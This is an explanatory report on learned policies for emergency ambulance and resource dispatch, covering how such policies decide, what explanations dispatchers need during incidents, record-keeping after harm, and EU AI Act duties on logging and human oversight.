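# Explaining learned resource-allocation decisions during emergencies

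## Emergency allocation, learned policies and what counts as an explanation

Emergency resource allocation means deciding where scarce resources go during an incident or in the hours before one. An ambulance service, for example, chooses the station where an idle crew waits and the crew that answers a call. The operator, who may be an ambulance dispatcher, a fire commander or an electricity grid controller, is responsible for the choice. Operators have long worked from fixed rules, but researchers now also build learned policies. A learned policy maps the current situation to an action, and a computer fits this mapping to past records or simulated incidents. The policy can account for factors that a fixed rule ignores, such as where the next call will probably come from. But it usually outputs only the choice, and an operator who has seconds to act and may later have to answer for the result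 has reason to ask why.

### From emergency call to dispatched unit

*Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2026) describes the usual sequence of an ambulance response, though services differ considerably. A call-taker asks the caller scripted questions that branch according to the answers. Two widely used question systems sort emergencies into 30 to 40 types of complaint, each with 4 to 17 subtypes, and the subtype determines how urgent the call is and what kind of crew it needs. A dispatcher then sends an ambulance or puts the call in a queue. Calls have to wait when every ambulance is busy, but a dispatcher may also hold a minor call when few are free, to keep an ambulance available for a more serious one. The crew drives to the patient, provides treatment, and sometimes takes the patient to a hospital and hands them over.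 It then cleans the vehicle and becomes available again.

Few people do this work at a time. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes two Swedish dispatch centres where two or three nurses answer the calls and a single dispatcher sends the vehicles. Together the centres serve about half a million people with 32 ambulances at peak hours. Dispatchers must also meet response-time targets. *Efficiency and Fairness in Ambulance Planning* (Jagtenberg, 2016) reports that in the Netherlands an ambulance must reach the most urgent calls within 15 minutes in 95 per cent of cases, and the next class within 30 minutes.

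Allocation covers two decisions that differ in timing and number of options. Dispatch means choosing a unit for a reported incident, and placement means choosing where idle units wait before a call. *On Algorithmic Decision Procedures in Emergency Response Systems* (Pettet, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with 20 units and 30 waiting places. A dispatcher has at most 20 options for a given incident, but there are about 7.3 × 10²⁵ ways to distribute the units. Dispatch software typically lets a person send a unit within 5 to 10 seconds, while placement can be decided in the quiet minutes between calls.

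### The nearest-unit rule

Most services follow the nearest-unit rule, which is to always send the closest available unit. Dutch dispatchers do so "almost always", in Jagtenberg's words, unless the incident needs a special vehicle. Fire departments typically do the same with their trucks (Usanov, van de Ven and van der Mei, 2019). According to Jagtenberg, a 1972 proof showed that the rule can be suboptimal. The closest unit may be the only one near a busy district, and sending it reduces coverage, which is how quickly the remaining free units could reach the next incidents.

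Agencies still have reasons to send the nearest unit. First responders told Pettet and colleagues that it is almost impossible to judge an incident's severity from a call for help. If a dispatcher holds back the nearest ambulance for later patients and the current caller turns out to be dying, the service has made a grave and avoidable mistake. *A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models* (2020) therefore treats nearest-unit dispatch as a moral constraint. *Designing Decision Support Systems for Emergency Response* (Pettet, Baxter and colleagues, 2022) adds that agencies mention legal constraints too, and *Artificial Intelligence for Emergency Response* (2023) gives a similar account, limited to critical incidents. The evidence for a legal constraint is second-hand, based on what agencies told researchers, and much of it comes from one group of collaborators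 around Vanderbilt University.

The claim about severity has some independent support. Spangler and colleagues studied moments when one ambulance came free while several low-priority patients were waiting. Working as usual, Swedish dispatchers and trained nurses with a structured interview to guide them sent the ambulance to the patient with the worst vital signs 62.5 per cent of the time, counting ties as correct. This was only a little better than the 55.7 per cent expected from random choice. These patients had already been triaged as not very urgent, so the figures concern fine distinctions, and a score based on vital signs is an imperfect measure of need.

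In practice, dispatchers don't always send the closest ambulance. The same Swedish centres typically keep one ambulance back for calls that need lights and sirens, so low-priority patients wait. Researchers have also proposed rules that treat the two classes of call differently. Guigues and colleagues describe one by Andersson and Värbrand from 2007, which sends the closest ambulance to the most urgent calls. For other calls, it selects from the ambulances that can arrive within a set time the one whose departure least reduces cover in the worst-covered zone. A zone's cover is the sum of a term for each nearby ambulance, larger the shorter its travel time, divided by the zone's expected demand.

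Pettet and colleagues keep nearest-unit dispatch and instead let the computer reposition idle units between incidents, so that the nearest unit is more often close to the caller. This spares the service from knowingly passing over a caller. The trade-off remains, because moving a unit towards one district takes it away from another, but the service makes that choice before anyone calls for help.

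### A choice between two ambulances

An example with simple, invented numbers shows what a service can gain by not sending the nearest ambulance. A low-priority call comes in while two ambulances are free. Unit A is 4 minutes away and is the only cover for a busy town centre. Unit B is 9 minutes away in a quiet area. While the chosen unit is away, the service expects 0.5 life-threatening calls in A's area if it sends A, or 0.05 in B's area if it sends B. Each of those calls would wait 8 minutes longer than if the local unit had stayed. Each minute of delay has a weight of 10 for a life-threatening call and 1 for a low-priority call.

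Sending A causes 4 weighted minutes of delay for the present caller and 40 (0.5 × 8 × 10) for the calls that A would otherwise have answered, a total of 44. For B, the figures are 9 and 4, a total of 13. A policy that minimises the total therefore sends B, and the caller waits five minutes longer than they would have for A.

The same calculation can account for the agencies' worry about severity. If the present caller is in mortal danger, each of the caller's minutes counts 10, the totals become 80 for A and 94 for B, and A, the nearest unit, is the better choice. If the service is unsure, it can use probabilities. With these weights, A has the lower expected total only if the chance that the call is life-threatening exceeds about 69 per cent. A critic could reply that the dispute is about the ten-to-one weighting itself, which arithmetic cannot settle.

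*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the standard machine-learning vocabulary for such choices. The state is the information the policy uses to choose. In Pettet and colleagues' model for Nashville, the state lists the incidents waiting for help and, for every unit, its position, its destination and whether it is busy. An action is one of the permitted choices, here "send A" or "send B". A reward is a number that scores the immediate result of an action. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over several actions. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the total reward over time, averaged over possible futures. Expected cost applies the same idea to harm. It is the policy's estimate of all present and future harm that follows from an action. In the example, the expected costs are 44 and 13.

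Nobody has to supply those totals to a learning program. Q-learning, a common algorithm of this type, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each trial it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The factor γ determines how much later rewards count, and α determines how much a single experience changes the estimate. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and the one this experience suggests. After enough simulated shifts, the estimate for "send A" would include the effect of delayed calls in the town centre, although cover appears nowhere in the program's code. When there are too many states to list, a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

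What a policy learns depends heavily on what its reward measures. Tonwe (2025), in *OPTIC-ER*, trained a dispatch policy in a simulation of Rivers State in Nigeria. Its reward is 1 − α(t − t*), where t is the travel time from the chosen facility, t* is the shortest travel time available and α is here a penalty per unit of time lost. Every incident is a separate episode, so the reward for a choice never reflects its effect on later calls. The policy picked the fastest facility in all 500 test incidents. It had learned the nearest-unit rule, with distance measured along the road. Given the two ambulances above, a policy with this reward would send A.

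Changing the performance measure can lead to decisions most dispatchers would not want. Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2016), in *Dynamic ambulance dispatching*, looked for policies that minimise the share of ambulances arriving after a time limit, which was 12 minutes in their simulations of the Utrecht region. Under that measure, a patient whom no ambulance can reach in time counts as late however long the wait. The thesis version describes places that only one base can reach within the limit. When that base's ambulance is out, the computed policy may send a vehicle from the far side of the region and keep the closer one for calls it can still reach in time. A simpler rule built on the same idea cut late arrivals by 18 per cent but lengthened the average response time by 37 per cent. Jagtenberg and colleagues do not claim that services should prefer this rule to sending the nearest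 unit. An operator who saw only the recommended vehicle could not tell that the policy had in effect given no weight to how much longer the patient would wait.

### Risk scores, trained policies and online planners

Three quite different learned components go by the name of AI for dispatch, and they call for different explanations.

The Swedish risk score that Spangler and colleagues tested ranks patients using gradient boosting, a technique that adds together many small decision trees. It draws on 2,367 variables, most of them words and word pairs from the call-taker's notes and answers to the scripted questions. From these it estimates the chances of four outcomes: an abnormal first assessment by the crew, transport to hospital with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and hospital admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days. The tool combines the estimates with weights of 4,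 2, 1 and 1. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier version, trained on records from 2016 and 2017, that already predicted hospital outcomes when checked on patients from 2018. The score does not indicate which vehicle to send. In the two-ambulance example, it could help to judge how ill the caller is, but the dispatcher would still choose between A and B.

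Reinforcement learning produces a policy that chooses the action itself. The program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, receives rewards and adjusts until its choices score well. Because the heavy computation happens during training, the finished policy answers almost at once. Policies can also be learned by imitation. In *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025) first computed what a dispatcher with full knowledge of all future calls would have done. They then trained a model to match those decisions as closely as possible without that knowledge. The model outputs numbers that define an optimisation problem, whose solution is the recommended dispatch or waiting place. Anyone who wants to know why the policy recommended B would therefore have to examine the statistical model and the optimiser together.

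An online planner makes each decision when it is due, instead of following a finished policy. It simulates possible futures from the present state and picks the action that does best across them. The usual method, Monte Carlo tree search, arranges the possibilities as a branching tree and devotes most of its computation to the branches that look promising. The search involves no training, but the planner learns its model of the world from data. In the Nashville work, that model consists of a forecast of when and where incidents will occur and an estimate of how long crews take to deal with them. Pettet and colleagues (2022) prefer planners because cities change, and a trained policy may be out of date by the time a service deploys it. A planner can account for a new forecast or a broken-down ambulance immediately. Its drawback is computing time, so the group divides the city into regions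 or lets each vehicle plan for itself. For the choice between A and B, a planner would have simulated many afternoons with A away and many with B away. The record of those simulations is in principle an answer to "why B?", but a dispatcher could hardly read it in ten seconds.

### What services have used by late 2026

Risk scores have the clearest record of live use. In a trial from February 2021 to December 2024, dispatchers in Uppsala could select waiting low-priority patients on the screen and press a button. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the screen then marked the patient with the highest risk score. Dispatchers still conferred with the nurses and could choose a different patient. The centre in Västmanland joined the trial in June 2024. The published results do not show whether either centre has kept using the tool since the trial. Spangler and colleagues also cite an earlier randomised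 trial by Blomberg and colleagues, in which a learned system alerted call-takers to possible cardiac arrests.

The published tests of tree search and of policies trained by reinforcement learning are simulations. Tonwe worked entirely in a simulator. Pettet and colleagues ran their planners on incident data from Nashville and wrote in 2020 that principled methods had "failed to be accepted into real systems". Rautenstrauß and Schiffer's imitation-trained policy has also been tested only in a numerical study, based on emergency calls from San Francisco. In *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty*, Lin, Long and Nguyen (2026) present a system they developed with the Hong Kong Fire Services Department. It learns travel times from past trips and sends a second ambulance to a cardiac arrest only when the time this might save passes a threshold. It too has been evaluated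 only with historical records and simulations. Some agency may be running a trained policy or a planner without having published anything about it.

In 2015 a screen in the call centre of the Dutch region of Flevoland displayed advice on where to move idle ambulances, based on a formula that people had written by hand. Jagtenberg explains that if each ambulance is busy a fraction q of the time and k of them can reach a neighbourhood with demand d, the expected covered demand is d(1 − q^k). With q at 0.3, the first ambulance covers 70 per cent of the demand, a second adds 21 per cent and a third about 6 per cent. The program recommends sending a free vehicle to the base where it would add the most expected coverage. Performance seemed better than a year earlier, but Jagtenberg had too few observations to be confident of this.

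### Explanation, rationale and faithfulness

An explanation is information that tells a person why the policy chose a particular action. "Send B" is only a recommendation. The totals of 13 and 44 show that the policy rates B as much the better choice, but not why. The operator has an explanation once they learn that the difference comes from the town centre. An explanation may be contrastive, answering "why B and not A?", or counterfactual, stating what would have had to differ for the policy to send A. In the example, the policy would have sent A if the call had been life-threatening.

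A rationale is a short explanation in words, given with the action. For the two ambulances it might read: "Send B. A is the only cover for the centre, and a life-threatening call may well come in there before A is back." A dispatcher can read this quickly and repeat it to a crew that wonders why it was sent when another ambulance was closer.

A faithful rationale reports what actually determined the action, which a clear rationale may fail to do. Suppose the screen had read "Send B. Traffic is heavy on A's route." Most dispatchers would accept this as plausible, but traffic played no part in the calculation, which put A 4 minutes away. A faithful rationale can also be wrong. If the forecast of 0.5 calls is out of date because a street festival in the centre ended an hour ago, the faithful rationale repeats the policy's mistake, but it gives the dispatcher a chance to notice the mistake, which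 the remark about traffic does not.

A readable policy is simple enough for a person to trace from inputs to action. One such policy sends the nearest unit to every life-threatening call. For a low-priority call, it passes over a unit that is the only cover for a busy area if another can arrive within ten minutes. Anyone can check that this policy leads to B. It explains its own choices faithfully because the operator reads the same rule that makes the decision. It may leave other questions open, such as why the limit is ten minutes and not eight. The nearest-unit rule is about as readable as a policy can be, which is part of its appeal to people who have to defend their decisions.

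When people can't read a policy directly, they need a post hoc explanation, which is computed after the choice by a separate procedure. For example, a neural network might look at the whole fleet and return only "B". An analyst could give it the same situation with a spare ambulance added in the town centre and see whether it now sends A. If it does, "A was the only cover" is a reasonable explanation of the original choice. Saulières makes the same distinction, between policies that people can interpret by their form and explanations produced after learning. This matters to the operator because a post hoc explanation can misdescribe the policy even when the policy chose the right ambulance.

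## What operators use an explanation for during an incident

During a shift, an operator can use the reason behind a recommendation to notice that the system is missing a fact, decide whether to override the recommendation, tell crews and colleagues the plan, and brief whoever takes over. How much each use matters depends on how dispatchers work. For *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) watched a Welsh dispatch team before anyone had built an AI tool for it, to find out whether and where such a tool could help.

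### The Welsh critical care hub

The Welsh Ambulance Service's control centre in Cwmbran receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day. Ordinary dispatchers each cover one area and together handle every call. A separate two-person desk, the critical care hub, covers all of Wales and looks for the few patients who would benefit from intensive care at the scene. It sends a specialist team to about 15 incidents a day, by helicopter or fast road vehicle, from four bases. A critical care clinician, who also works shifts in the field, and an experienced allocator staff the desk. They work for 12 hours at a time, each with at least four large screens, a telephone and a radio.

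A researcher spent more than 50 hours with the hub staff at work, including five shift handovers, and about 50 more in meetings and discussions. The researcher also took structured notes during 22 hours of work across three day shifts and two night shifts, using the first five hours to develop a scheme for classifying conversations. Ethical approval required the researcher to sit where the screens were unreadable, so the notes cover what the two people said and where they directed their attention, but not what they clicked.

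Most dispatches follow three decisions. Hub staff first decide which calls to open from a list that shows each call as a single line and holds about 100 calls at quiet times and up to 250 at busy ones. They open more than half. They then decide whether to seek information from the scene. Usually they listen to the call in progress and send written questions for the call-taker to ask, but they may also contact an ambulance crew that has already arrived. Fewer than 2 per cent of calls get this far. Finally, the clinician decides whether to send a team, and does so for fewer than 1 per cent of calls.

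Hub staff were reluctant to let software suggest dispatches directly. They felt that human oversight would mean little unless they had reviewed the information from the scene themselves. At a minimum, they wanted to see the system's reasoning and its source evidence, such as compelling content from the call record or a statement from someone at the scene whose role was clear, like a paramedic or a bystander. They also wanted to see the intermediate steps they would have taken themselves.

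One member of staff compared such a system with a colleague who, when asked about a judgement, gives a very short answer that is easy to probe and challenge. Staff expected a machine's answer to be long and disconnected, and thought they would have to word their questions carefully to avoid misunderstandings. They also worried that the software would show its evidence by taking over the screen they were using. These are opinions about an imagined tool from one highly specialised desk, and a well-designed system might answer just as briefly as a colleague. But they still set a demanding standard for any rationale that a dispatcher has to read during an incident.

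Staff agreed very strongly that any algorithmic help should come early in the process, and Wilson and colleagues chose the first decision for their next experiments. They have in mind a simple score shown in the existing call list, using data that are already electronic. A clinician can check a high score by opening the call, so it hardly needs an explanation. Calls wrongly scored low are harder to catch, because staff may never open them. Even a simple hint can create work. The service once let call-takers flag calls that might interest the hub, but removed the function because call-takers flagged many unsuitable calls and missed many suitable ones.

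### Noticing a missing fact

Much of what hub staff know is not in any database. They know which hospital is short of capacity today and which team started the shift with faulty equipment. They also know roughly when a busy team will be free and what an ambulance crew can really do, which often differs from the official record. Wilson and colleagues judge that entering every such change into a machine would be too much work to be practical. Any allocation policy will therefore sometimes have incomplete information, and an explanation can help the operator see what is missing.

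In the two-ambulance example, the screen shows: "Send B. A is the only cover for the centre." Suppose a third ambulance is about to leave the hospital in the town centre. Its crew has radioed the dispatcher to say so but has not yet updated its status. The dispatcher can see at once that the policy hasn't counted this vehicle. If the third ambulance covers the centre fully, the expected penalty for sending A falls from 44 weighted minutes to 4, below the 13 for B.

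A rationale that gives only the decisive reason exposes only errors in that reason, so the same rationale would not help if the missing fact concerned B. If B's crew had reported a broken stretcher, a dispatcher who remembered this could not tell from a sentence about the town centre whether the policy had allowed for it. The display would also need to show the system's record of the recommended unit, for example "B: 9 minutes away, fully equipped".

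Some of the missing information is hard to record. Hub clinicians described listening to background sounds during calls. If they hear a baby crying when the caller reports a choking child, they immediately ask whether that baby is the patient. A system that rates the call as critical because the caller said "choking" should show that word, so that a clinician who has heard the crying knows the rating didn't account for it.

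### Deciding whether to override

A dispatcher who finds an error still has to judge whether it changes the recommendation. Suppose the dispatcher knows that a street festival in the centre has ended, and so expects 0.25 life-threatening calls there while A is away, half the policy's figure. The total for sending A would then be 4 + (0.25 × 8 × 10), or 24 weighted minutes, still more than the 13 for B. The two options are equal at about 0.11 expected calls. A dispatcher who knew only that the forecast was out of date might override the recommendation and choose the worse option.

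A counterfactual explanation would give the dispatcher the missing threshold: "A becomes the better choice only if the centre is less than a quarter as busy as assumed in the forecast." Many dispatchers could judge whether a town centre is nearly empty, even though few could estimate an expected number of calls to two decimal places.

Dispatchers can also find out more before they accept or override a recommendation. The second decision at the Welsh hub is a choice of this kind. If an explanation shows that the recommendation depends on the caller being in no danger, the dispatcher knows what to ask. Asking takes time away from other calls, though, and hub staff look into fewer calls when they are busy, so they may not read an explanation on a Saturday night that they would find useful on a quiet morning.

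### Recognition-primed decisions and the form of an explanation

A comparison of expected costs suits a person who decides by comparing options, but experienced fire commanders say they seldom do. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters averaging 23 years' experience about incidents in which they had directed crews and equipment. Each described a demanding, non-routine incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back through it along a timeline, asking what the options were at each point and why the officer chose as he did.

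The interviews covered 156 decision points. Fewer than 12 per cent showed any evidence that the commander had compared two or more options side by side. In more than 80 per cent, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and a typical course of action for it. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) recounts that the first fire chief Klein interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions", and said he just followed protocol.

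In the recognition-primed decision model developed by Klein and his co-authors, an experienced person notices cues, recognises the type of situation and immediately thinks of a workable action. The model's central claim, according to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, is that experience can make the first option a person considers a plausible one. ShadowBox Training adds that experts simulate how events will unfold, so they can test a single option without ranking it against others.

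The evidence comes from memories of incidents, most of them from the previous year, and the researchers often had to infer what alternatives a commander had. To avoid finding only what they expected, the interviewers first looked for signs of rules and deliberate comparison, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none. The percentages describe how commanders believed they had decided and don't show that recognition led to the best decision.

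If dispatchers think in a similar way, a useful rationale would name the type of situation, the cue that identifies it and what is likely to happen next. "Last ambulance in the centre on a Saturday night" describes a situation that a dispatcher knows, unlike the comparison "44 against 13". The comparison becomes useful when the recommendation differs from the dispatcher's first idea. In the example, a dispatcher used to the nearest-unit rule would expect A, and so needs to know what makes this case different.

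An explanation in this form can also mislead. The policy in the example chooses by calculating totals, not by recognising a situation, so the phrase about Saturday night is faithful only if the risk of leaving the centre without cover determined those totals. Fire commanders work at the scene, where they can see smoke and flames, while dispatchers choose among similar vehicles on a screen, so Klein's interviews with commanders don't show how often dispatchers decide by recognition.

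### Telling crews and colleagues

*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) examines software in Copenhagen that alerts dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests during emergency calls. It notes that these dispatchers usually don't have to explain their decisions to anyone. But allocation involves more people, because several crews and dispatchers have to act on the same plan.

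At the Welsh hub, the two staff spoke to each other or to someone outside the hub about every two minutes. Most often they exchanged updates on the general situation, such as which teams were free or which calls were competing for the same team. They gave each other these updates about ten times an hour and asked for them about three times an hour. Habits varied widely between pairs. In the busiest hour of one shift, 20 of the 24 exchanges about the general situation were unrequested updates. In the busiest hour of another shift, when the same allocator worked with a different partner, only 4 of 29 were. Software that gave its reasons only on request would therefore suit some pairs better than others.

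When the dispatcher sends B, the reason is useful to A's crew as well as B's. A's crew learns that it is the only cover for the centre, so it knows not to refuel on the edge of town and to report any fault with the vehicle immediately. Radio contact with crews at the scene often breaks up, and people use short sentences and repeat the important phrases. Shortening an explanation before reading it out takes the dispatcher time, and the explanation may lose its meaning.

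### Handing over to the next shift

At each of the five handovers the researcher attended, the outgoing staff gave a short spoken summary of the situation. The morning shift then contacts its partners around the country to find out who is filling each role, which resources are available and how the night's events still affect the day. For example, a major trauma unit may be closed, so patients have to go elsewhere. Staff keep this information in their heads or on paper and update it throughout the shift.

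The incoming shift also inherits the automated policy's decisions and may not understand them. Suppose a dispatcher starts work at 7 am and sees that a patient with a minor injury has been waiting for 45 minutes, although an ambulance is free. Without a reason, the wait looks like an oversight, and the dispatcher may well send the ambulance. A note could read: "Waiting since 6.15 so that the centre keeps one ambulance. Send when the second unit is free, about 7.10."

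A handover note has to remain correct after the decision is made. If the policy recalculates every minute, the reason for a decision at 6.15 may no longer apply at 7, so the note should give both the current reason and the time the wait began. Wilson and colleagues observed people briefing other people and did not test machine-written notes, so it is still only a reasonable guess that such notes are useful at handover.

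### The London Ambulance Service in 1992

In October 1992, staff in London's ambulance control room lost track of what an automated allocation system was doing. Programmers had written the system to a detailed specification, so it was not a learned system. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes the paper method the system replaced. Call-takers filled in forms, a conveyor belt carried the forms to a collection point, and an allocator for one of three divisions chose a vehicle after consulting notes that staff kept for each ambulance. This was slow, and staff relied on memory to spot two calls about the same incident. The new system was meant to propose an ambulance automatically for most calls and leave only the most complex to a human allocator.

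On 26 October the service began to rely solely on the computer's allocations and changed the layout of the control room. This left staff in unfamiliar positions, without paper records, and less able to work with the colleagues who had previously helped them solve problems. The computer needed almost perfect information about where each vehicle was and what it was doing. When that information was late or wrong, the system produced more warning messages, which led to more enquiries and repeat calls. According to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*, calls disappeared, some incidents received more than one ambulance and other patients waited several hours.

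The inquiry team found that on 26 and 27 October the computer had not failed in a technical sense and on the whole did what its designers intended, but the design had fatal flaws. The computer crashed on 4 November because of a minor programming error, and staff went back to pen and paper. The press reported deaths, but no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused one.

The inquiry team also noted that regularly second-guessing the system would impair its performance. Many staff found it a "strait jacket" and tried to keep some local flexibility, which caused further confusion. Overriding any system that plans ahead from its own records is risky, because if a dispatcher sends a different ambulance and the computer doesn't register the change, it bases its next allocation on incorrect records. An operator therefore needs a way to record an override in the system as well as a reason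 to make one.

In its main conclusions, the inquiry team blamed an impossible timetable, incomplete testing, poor project management and inadequate training, among other things, but not a lack of explanations. A note such as "last position received 20 minutes ago" might have helped an allocator to distrust a particular recommendation, but staff already facing a flood of messages could not have checked all 305 of London's emergency ambulances. According to Hansard (1992), the service chose a simpler remedy first, deciding on 28 October to add direct voice contact between the control room and ambulances where necessary, to make sure that the ambulances were on their way.

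### Whether validation can replace explanation

Some researchers argue that operators don't need reasons from a tool that good trials have shown to work. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, calls this the "Validation View" and the opposing position the "Explanation View". She discusses both using the Copenhagen cardiac-arrest alert, which comes from a neural network and gives no reason or level of confidence. On recorded calls, the network found more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, and sooner. In a live trial, however, dispatchers with the alert did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those without it.

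Amann and colleagues set out the case for relying on validation. Health professionals may care more about whether a source is trustworthy than about how it reached its answer. An explanation can distract them from errors by giving them too much to process, and they may mistake a correlation for a cause. A post hoc explanation may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. On this view, developers should focus on accuracy and large trials.

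Amann and colleagues reply that a trial tests the tool together with its users. If dispatchers don't trust the alert, they will ignore it, and the trial will fail however accurate the software is. Dispatchers therefore have to trust the tool before there is evidence to justify that trust. But Amann and colleagues accept that there are other ways to build trust, such as involving dispatchers in the design and teaching them what earlier tests have shown, which weakens the objection considerably.

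Their other argument is that a dispatcher who doubts an unexplained alert can only follow it or ignore it. The dispatcher cannot tell which alerts are wrong, yet remains responsible for the decision. Amann and colleagues conclude that such a tool drives decisions more than it supports them. They suggest highlighting the words in the call that most influenced the alert. But they concede that patients might do better if dispatchers followed the alert in most cases, or even had no part in the decision, which strongly supports the Validation View.

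Hildt largely builds on the analysis by Amann and colleagues, and neither paper argues that validation alone is enough. She points out that no study has investigated why the dispatchers ignored the alerts. The lack of reasons may have contributed, but so may the many false alarms. An explanation would have to be clear instantly and could make a wrong alert more convincing. Amann and colleagues, two of whom helped initiate the alert tool, based their analysis on workshops and imagined versions of the tool. Neither paper tested an explanation on dispatchers, so the reply to the Validation View rests on argument, not measured benefits. Amann and colleagues oppose a general rule for or against requiring explanations, and they insist that explanations do not justify skipping trials.

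A dispatcher can check the Copenhagen alert by asking the caller whether the patient is conscious and breathing. The caller's answers can't confirm that B is a better choice than A, because much of the benefit depends on calls that have not yet come in. If the system gives no reason, the dispatcher therefore has less information for judging an allocation than for judging an alert. A validated policy may still do better on average than the people who override it, in which case a service would have good grounds for discouraging overrides.

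The dispute depends largely on how often operators know a decisive fact that the system lacks, and whether an explanation helps them distinguish those cases from mere disagreement. A trial can measure how a policy performs over thousands of calls, including those where some information was missing, but a dispatcher can't learn from it that tonight's recommendation relies on an ambulance with a broken stretcher. To find out whether overrides help, a service would have to compare the result of each with what the recommended action would have achieved. Wilson and colleagues describe how difficult this comparison is even for human decisions. The Welsh records show which patients received critical care after the hub sent a team, but seldom show who would have benefited from a team that the hub did not send.

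## Records, audit and legal duties to explain

After a patient dies waiting for an ambulance, people who were not in the control room may ask why the service sent the vehicle it did. They often ask months or years later, when the dispatcher has forgotten the call. A reason shown on screen for a few seconds is useless by then unless the service saved it, along with the information it was based on and the name of the person who made the choice.

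### Who can ask for an account

In England, the family is usually the first to hear about a serious safety incident. If the incident has caused serious harm or death, the law requires an NHS ambulance trust to tell the patient or the patient's representatives, give a truthful account of what it knows so far, and apologise. A coroner who investigates the death must establish who died and when, where and how, and can order the trust to hand over records. The coroner may not rule on civil liability, but must report any risk of further deaths revealed by the evidence to whoever can act on it. The recipient has 56 days to reply. The Care Quality Commission, a regulator, inspects the trust as a whole. After a large failure, ministers can set up a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence.

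Families and coroners need different records from regulators. If the caller in the two-ambulance example died while B was on its way, the family and the coroner would want to know that A was free and five minutes closer, why the service had rated the call as low priority, and whether five minutes would have made a difference. The regulator would want to see every case in which the software recommended passing over a closer ambulance, and how many of those callers turned out to be critically ill. The service can only produce that count if it has kept all the recommendations in a searchable form, including the ones that dispatchers rejected.

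### Decision logs

Dispatch software stores the time of each call, its code, the unit sent and when it arrived, but rarely the reasons for what happened. At major incidents, UK police, fire and ambulance commanders therefore keep a decision log, in which they or a trained "loggist" record each important decision, when it was made and why. All three services use the Joint Decision Model to structure these decisions. Commanders gather information, assess the risks and form a working strategy, consider their powers and procedures, identify options and contingencies, then act and review the result. Before acting, they also ask why they are doing this, what they think will happen and whether the benefit is proportionate to the risk.

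A log written at the time lets an inquiry judge commanders on what they knew then, not on what emerged later. But it does not always explain their decisions accurately. The fire commanders Klein and colleagues interviewed had rarely compared options, so a form with a heading for options may lead commanders to list alternatives they never considered. Dispatchers handling ordinary calls have no time to write an entry for each call.

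Software can save its inputs and outputs for every call, ideally in enough detail for an investigator to replay the decision, but it cannot record the dispatcher's reasoning. For the two ambulances, a useful entry might read: "18.42. System recommended B (9 min) over A (4 min), A only cover for centre. Dispatcher accepted. Call-taker confirmed patient alert and breathing normally." The last sentence shows that someone checked the assumption behind the recommendation. Without it, an investigator could not tell whether the dispatcher had considered the recommendation or accepted it without thinking.

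### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

Annex III of the European Union's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 5(d) covers systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, to set priorities for dispatching them, or to triage emergency patients. The Swedish risk score, the Copenhagen cardiac-arrest alert and a learned policy that picks the ambulance all fall under this point. Point 2 covers safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A learned policy that disconnects customers to prevent a blackout would probably count as a safety component, but software that only plans generation at the lowest price might not.

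Some allocation tools may fall outside the Act. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so these duties do not apply to a program that always picks the nearest unit, however badly it works. Point 5(d) does not mention moving idle ambulances before anyone calls, so it is unclear from the wording alone whether a learned placement policy is covered, even though it affects who waits longest for help. Under Article 6(3), a developer may also argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions, for example if it only performs a preparatory task. That would be hard to argue for a tool that shows a dispatcher which vehicle to send.

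The Act's high-risk duties for Annex III systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. Systems that a public authority was using before the starting date may have longer. The Act as adopted in 2024 gives them until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly.

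### Logging, instructions and human oversight

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, here the ambulance service or grid company that uses it. Under Article 12, the provider must build a high-risk system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The records must make it possible to identify risks and monitor how the system is working. The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, but not for dispatch. A provider could therefore argue that a log complies if it stores "recommended B at 18.42" and nothing about A, though the Act requires traceability suited to the system's purpose.

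Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the service deploying it to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider's instructions must state, among other things, the system's accuracy, its known risks, how people can oversee it and how to read its logs. If the system has features that help explain its output, the instructions must describe them, but the article does not require the provider to include such features.

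Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is running. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse a recommendation, and stop the system. This is hard to achieve in grid control if the system has to act before a person can read anything. The article allows oversight measures to vary with the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a grid company could argue that people should supervise the policy's settings and limits instead of each action.

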